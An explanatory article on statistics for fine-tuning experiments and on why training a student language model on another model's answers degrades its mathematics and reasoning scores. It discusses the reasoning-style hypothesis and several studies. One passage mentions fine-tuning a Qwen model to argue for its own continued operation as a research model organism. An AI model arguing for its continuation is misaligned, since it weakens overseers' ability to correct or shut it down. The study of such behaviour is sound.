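Many of the useful predictions in the table of remedies are that a remedy will change little. Finding no significant difference doesn't confirm such a prediction, because an experiment with ten items would rarely find one even if the remedy had an effect. For this reason, İşcan does not treat the tie of 8 tasks to 8 as evidence that the real adapter was equivalent to no treatment.

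An equivalence test requires a margin, the largest difference the experimenter will ignore. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) recommends two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference above the margin and the other to rule out a difference below minus the margin. In practice, the 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely between these two limits.

In the worked example, matched prompts left the original model at 70%. If 14 answers improved and 14 got worse, the 90% interval runs from −2.2 to 2.2 points. The experimenter can claim equivalence with a margin of 3 points but not with one of 2. Singh also gives a formula for planning the number of items:

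$$n=\left(\frac{(1.645+0.842)\sqrt{p_d}}{m}\right)^2$$

Here $p_d$ is the share of answers that change between right and wrong, and $m$ is the margin. With $p_d = 0.07$ and a margin of 2 points, $n$ is about 1,080, and halving the margin quadruples $n$. If the true difference is zero, a sample of this size gives an 80% chance of success.

Cacioli's results show that a small measured difference does not establish equivalence. One hypothesis was that training on science would change a measure of the model's self-knowledge by no more than 0.17 in other subjects. In geography the measured change was only 0.059, but the 90% interval ran from −0.470 to 0.324, so the true change could have exceeded 0.17.

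### Several training runs

Scores also vary by chance between training runs, and adding test items doesn't reduce this variation. Two runs of the same recipe can differ because of the order of the examples or the random initial values of the adapter. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of $3\sqrt2$, or 4.2 points, before counting any uncertainty from the test items. With five runs per arm, the standard deviation of the difference between the two averages falls to 1.9 points. If a remedy only changes generation, its effect on one particular failing model can be established without new training runs, but a claim about the training recipe requires them.

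Singh's compression experiment compared two ways of storing a model's weights with fewer bits, using five random samples of the calibration text that both methods need. In five of eight comparisons, changing the sample could reverse which method scored higher. Fine-tuning may be more or less variable, but a ranking of remedies from one run each is weak evidence of which works best.

### Writing down the predictions

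A mask that raises the score from 40% to 52% can seem to support either collapse, because 12 points came back, or damage, because 19 points are still missing. The experimenter can prevent this dispute by recording beforehand what each explanation predicts. For example, collapse alone might require a score of at least 66% under the mask and damage alone a score of at most 45%, with anything in between counting as a mixture. The record should also name the main comparison, the equivalence margin and the correction for comparing several arms.

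Preregistration doesn't repair a flawed design. Cacioli registered the hypotheses, controls and tests before training, and every hypothesis failed. A later check found that this was likely because science had been identified as the weak subject using a compressed version of the model. The experiment used an uncompressed version, in which science ranked second best of four subjects. Cacioli reported the planned tests as failures and labelled the explanation post hoc.

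## Why does training on another model's answers lower mathematics scores?

Developers often fine-tune one model (the student) on answers written by another (the teacher). The student sometimes gets worse at mathematics, even when the teacher excels at it and the training questions are ordinary chat. Prasanna and colleagues investigated this effect in May 2026, and two months later de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) studied it in other settings in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. Both groups call text written by a different model "off-model".

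Prasanna and colleagues tentatively conclude that the student model adopts a way of reasoning that it is bad at. If they are right, distribution shift, instruction-following collapse and representation damage don't explain every fine-tuning failure.

### What got worse

The researchers trained LoRA adapters on a teacher's answers to questions from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The models included several versions of Qwen and Llama, as well as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as teachers. Each student then attempted 200 problems each from IFEval (checkable instructions), MMLU, MATH-500 and Olympiads, which generally requires long solutions.

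Scores on IFEval and MMLU mostly held steady, but some students did much worse on MATH-500 and Olympiads, with the largest drops on the harder MATH-500 problems. The size of the drop varied a lot between pairs of student and teacher, but the researchers show it only in charts. With 200 problems, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points, so small differences between pairs could be due to chance.

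An MMLU answer is a single token, whereas the mathematics problems need many steps, so the loss may have more to do with long reasoning than with mathematics. Alpaca contains a few simple mathematics problems, but removing them from the training data made no difference.

### Is the teacher too weak?

A student that imitates a weak teacher might pick up its level of ability along with its phrasing. To test this, the researchers fitted a line to the drop in the student's score and the gap in ability between student and teacher. If $g$ is the student's lead over the teacher and $d$ the drop, the line has the form

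$$d = a\,(g + 0.13)$$

The researchers report only −0.13, the gap at which the line predicts no drop. This suggests that a teacher must be 13 points better than the student to avoid lowering the student's score. At equal ability, the predicted drop is $0.13a$, or 6.5 points if the slope $a$ were 0.5. The researchers call it substantial.

This regression is weak evidence by itself. Most of the fit comes from the Llama models, which are poor at mathematics and also harm other models trained on their answers. Without them, the correlation falls to 0.389, so the gap explains only about 15% of the variation. A more convincing result is that Qwen students also got worse after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, which are both stronger than the Qwen models.

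De la Fuente and Conmy ran a cleaner comparison. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to show concern for animal welfare and, separately, to argue for its own continued operation. GPT-4.1 wrote the first version of every answer, and different models then rewrote those answers. The researchers measured the side effects on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

| Model that rewrote the answers | GPQA after training |
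|---|---|
| The student itself | 67.2% and 68.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, a larger relative | 67.5% and 69.4% |
| GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% to 60.4% |
| No training | 72.7% to 74.2% |

The teacher's similarity to the student mattered more than its strength. But training on the student's own rewrites also lowered mathematics scores by a few points, and it taught the intended behaviour less strongly than training on GPT-4.1's rewrites did. Part of the advantage of the student's rewrites may be that they changed the model less.

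### Is the text too surprising?

Prasanna and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the perplexity of the teacher's answers and the drop in mathematics scores. This is evidence against the explanation that text to which the student assigns low probability does harm by causing large, erratic changes in the weights. They also trained students on lists of three-digit numbers from Llama-3.1-8B. These lists had a higher perplexity than the chat answers but did much less harm.

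This control rules out less than it seems to. The student's average loss on the teacher's text, which is the logarithm of its perplexity, has two parts:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{T}[\log p_S] = H(p_T) + \mathrm{KL}(p_T\,\|\,p_S)$$

Here $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the next token. $H$ measures how unpredictable the teacher's text is to the teacher itself, and KL measures how much the two models' probabilities differ. If the teacher writes random digits and the student already gives each digit a probability of 10%, the perplexity is 10 per digit but the student has nothing to learn. Training on number lists can therefore leave the student almost unchanged even when their perplexity is high.

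The test does not rule out a version of the hypothesis based on disagreement. According to *RL's Razor*, forgetting depends on the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models, measured on the new task. In the rewriting experiment, the harm was also greater when the student assigned a lower probability to the teacher's text, although the teachers also differed in other ways.

Another experiment by de la Fuente and Conmy had a similar result. Training Qwen3-32B on reasoning and answers by Claude Opus, all written from a philosophical perspective centred on impermanence, lowered GPQA from about 70% to 48.0%. When the researchers excluded the 5% of tokens to which the original Qwen assigned the lowest probability from the loss, the score was 63.3%. Excluding a random 5% instead would show how much of this gain comes from the choice of tokens.

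The learning rate could also matter. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* that a smaller learning rate can substantially reduce the harm fine-tuning does to general capabilities. Text that differs more from what the model would write itself may need a smaller learning rate, so comparing teachers at one rate could exaggerate the differences between them.

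### Has training added noise to the weights?

If training on another model's answers worked like random noise in the weights, the student should do worse under any prompt. Prasanna and colleagues tested this by training students on an equal mix of their own answers, labelled as mode A, and the teacher's answers, labelled as mode B. At test time, the system prompt contained one of the two labels.

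The students got worse in mode B but not in mode A. Both results came from the same weights, so the students had not lost the ability to solve the problems. General noise can't explain why their performance dropped under only one label.

The experiment is weaker evidence about students that see only the teacher's answers, because half of the training data here came from the student itself. Such data also repaired damaged students, so it might have repaired some noise during training. Still, the remaining harm depended on the label, which suggests a learned habit.

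### Reasoning in an unfamiliar style

Prasanna and colleagues use "reasoning style" to mean the phrases, the order of steps, the ways of dividing a problem and the checks that a model habitually uses. Qwen models format mathematics in LaTeX (a notation for formulas) and often use similar formatting in chat. After training on Llama-3.1-8B's chat answers, they stopped using this formatting in both chat and mathematics. Reinforcement learning had taught these models to reason only in their own style, so they plausibly reason less well in another model's style.

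The researchers consider each piece of their evidence for this weak on its own but the combination convincing. They regard a recovery test as the strongest piece. In it, they trained the damaged students on chat answers that the same students had written before the damage. This usually restored the original mathematics scores quickly, although the answers were unrelated to the test problems. The recovery curves appear only in charts.

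That test has no control that uses the same questions with another model's answers, but de la Fuente and Conmy later ran one while trying to prevent the drop in Qwen3-32B's scores. They added 2,956 general questions to the 9,963 training examples written by Claude Opus. The fine-tuned model scored 71.7% on GPQA when Qwen had answered the general questions and 38.9% when Claude Sonnet had answered them. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gap is far too large to blame on the questions or the amount of extra training. Three runs with Qwen's answers averaged 68.7%.

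Prasanna and colleagues got a similar result from prefilling, where they started the damaged Qwen's solutions with text from the original Qwen. Longer openings give away more of the solution, so they gave the same openings to Llama models as a control. The damaged Qwen improved much faster than the Llama models as the openings got longer, which suggests that the openings did more than supply useful steps.

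The number lists fit this explanation too, because they contain no reasoning for the student to imitate.

The last test used prompts that supplied the teacher's style during training. A student that can copy the style from its prompt should be less likely to adopt it permanently. One version of the prompt contained ten Alpaca questions with Llama-3.1-8B's answers, and another contained a whole conversation with that model. The researchers removed these additions before testing. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 lost less ability than after ordinary training, but Llama-70B and Qwen3-4B benefited less. A control prompt with ten answers by Qwen3-30B never prevented the loss, so examples alone were not enough.

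### Training only the final answers

Some models write a long reasoning trace before a final answer. If the style of the reasoning causes the harm, training only on final answers should be safer. Prasanna and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on a teacher's answers with reasoning switched off, then switched it back on for the test. The models lost less ability, again according to a chart.

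Other experiments suggest that this result depends on the details of training. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on chemistry answers that had an empty block where the reasoning should be. On GSM8K, the model then produced a complete reasoning trace for only 60% of the problems. It solved 98% of those problems but only 80% of all problems, which implies that it solved about 53% of the rest. Leaving the empty block out of the loss largely prevented Qwen3-8B from learning to skip the reasoning, though this did not work for every model.

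In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied which model wrote each part of the training text. Qwen3-8B was the student and GPT-OSS-120B the teacher, and all 80,000 training questions were about programming. Their method, TESSY, alternates between the two models within the reasoning. The student writes connecting phrases such as "Okay, let's see", and the teacher writes the steps that solve the problem. Small classifiers determine where each passage ends. After the reasoning, the student writes the final answer.

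| Training text | LiveCodeBench-V5 (code) | OJBench (code) | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 18.8% | 69.2% | 60.2% |
| Everything by the teacher | 41.3% | 8.7% | 66.5% | 55.8% |
| Reasoning by the teacher, answer by the student | 47.9% | 12.5% | 69.1% | 54.3% |
| Reasoning by the student, answer by the teacher | 35.3% | 14.0% | 64.5% | 60.4% |
| TESSY | 62.9% | 25.4% | 70.1% | 59.3% |

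TESSY is the most direct test of style against content. The teacher wrote up to 77.65% of the tokens, yet the student improved at programming. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the combined texts were also better solutions than the teacher's, scoring 11 points higher on OJBench with a limit of 40,000 tokens.

The results from training examples in which one model wrote the reasoning and another wrote the final answer give mixed support to the idea that final answers are harmless. On GPQA, the teacher's reasoning did harm but its final answers did not. On LiveCodeBench-V5, the teacher's final answers did more harm than its reasoning, perhaps because the final answer to a programming problem contains the program itself. Mathematics scores changed little when the teacher wrote both parts, possibly because the training questions were about programming.

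### Evidence against the style explanation

An unusual voice is not enough to cause the loss. Prasanna and colleagues had student models answer chat questions like a pirate, then trained them on those answers with a normal system prompt. The students lost little or no ability except on IFEval, which directly penalises some features of pirate talk. If style causes the loss, it must be through the way a model works through a problem rather than its tone.

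Training a student model on its own text can also do harm. Huang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write reasoning and answers after seeing the teacher's answer. Training on the result lowered its AIME 2025 score from 69.2% to 62.3%, perhaps because the student learned to take shortcuts when it knew the answer in advance. In the online discussion, a commenter cited Thinking Machines' finding that Qwen3-32B followed instructions less well after training on its own outputs. As training changes the student, a fixed set of its answers matches what it would now write less and less, so whether text counts as the student's own may be a matter of degree.

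De la Fuente and Conmy also gave 400 problems from MATH to the students trained on animal-welfare answers. Scores fell by similar amounts whether the student or another model had rewritten the answers. They found a drop specific to another model's text only on GPQA, so the evidence for an effect on mathematics comes mainly from the original investigation.

Llama-3.3-70B's results are the hardest to explain. Prasanna and colleagues repeated the experiments with full fine-tuning on Llama-3.1-8B's answers. The Qwen students recovered completely after training on their own data, but Llama-70B recovered only partly and got worse under both mode labels. The researchers suggest that Llama-70B may not have distinguished reliably between its own answers and Llama-8B's, but they can't explain why this would matter only in full fine-tuning. If the two styles are that similar, an unfamiliar style is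 a poor explanation for the damage, and imitation of a weaker teacher looks more likely.

Repeated attempts gave an ambiguous result. The researchers let the original and damaged versions of Qwen3-30B try each Olympiads problem up to 64 times and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The gap between the versions narrowed but did not close. Some narrowing is unavoidable, because the chance of at least one success in $N$ independent attempts is

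$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If damage lowers the success rate $p$ on a problem from 30% to 10%, the gap is 20 points for one attempt, but over 64 attempts both versions of the model have a more than 99% chance of solving it at least once. The narrowing of the gap shows that the damaged model can still solve many of the problems occasionally. The remaining gap means that on some problems its chance of success has become very small.

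Reinforcement learning on Olympiads often restored performance, but not consistently. The researchers suspect better training settings would have helped, so the failures are weak evidence that the ability was gone.

Another commenter asked whether training on pairs of good and bad answers would cancel out the teacher's style. One of the researchers replied that they had tried this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. DPO caused no loss of ability, but it also failed to make a model talk like a pirate in an ordinary test of the method. It may therefore have been harmless only because it taught the model so little.

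### How reasoning style relates to the other explanations

The shift in subject from chat training to mathematics tests can't explain the loss, because students that trained on their own answers to the same chat questions kept most of their mathematical ability. A distribution shift during generation, of the kind Raschka describes, remains a possible explanation, because a student that starts a solution in the teacher's style must continue from text unlike the text on which it learned to reason. Changing the test questions would not remove this shift.

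If instruction following had collapsed, we would expect the quick recovery but not the stable IFEval scores. A mask on the final answer would also help little, because the model has already made its mistakes before it reaches that answer.

After full fine-tuning on Claude Opus's text, Qwen3-32B gave a readable final answer to only about 71% of the GPQA questions, compared with 98% for the original model. Its overall score was 50.5%, so it was right on about 71% of the questions it answered, about the same as the original model. The missing answers still do not explain the whole loss, because the fine-tuned model mostly failed to finish the hard questions, and the original model was more accurate on the questions that the fine-tuned model did finish. Letting the fine-tuned model write more would not have helped, because its unfinished attempts rarely reached an answer late.

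The recovery of the Qwen students is hard to reconcile with representation damage, at least if that means losing mathematical knowledge. Such damage remains possible for Llama-70B and for the problems that a damaged model could not solve in 64 attempts.

Failures caused by reasoning style therefore fall between the usual categories. The model interprets the request correctly, gives the right kind of answer and seems to retain most of its knowledge, but it uses that knowledge badly when working through the problem.

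### What a look inside the model could add

Prasanna and colleagues didn't examine activations in any of their tests, but other research suggests that activations do change. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* reports substantial drift in representations and outputs after fine-tuning on text that the model did not generate. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* finds that fine-tuning adapts some of the original model's features for reasoning and suppresses others. Drift alone doesn't show damage, and the suppressed features might return if the model writes in its old style again.

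A standard probe at the end of the prompt would not settle the question. The original model has usually not worked out the answer to a competition problem by that point, so the probe would probably fail on both models. It would be better to cross the weights with the text. The experimenter collects correct but unfinished solutions from the original and fine-tuned models and has each model complete both kinds. The two explanations then predict different results (invented accuracies):

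| | Continues the original's text | Continues the fine-tuned model's text |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76% | 58% |
| Fine-tuned model, if style is the cause | 73% | 52% |
| Fine-tuned model, if representations are damaged | 55% | 51% |

A probe can make the same comparison inside the models by predicting from their activations whether the last step of a partial solution is correct. Some of the solutions would contain deliberate errors. If style is the cause, a probe refitted to the fine-tuned model should work about as well as one fitted to the original when both models read text the original wrote. If it works worse even on that text, the fine-tuned model has probably lost information or no longer computes it.

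For student models trained with LoRA adapters, an experimenter could also remove the strongest component of the weight change, as Palit and colleagues did to recover lost facts. If this restored the mathematics scores, the experimenter would still have to check whether the old reasoning style had also returned.
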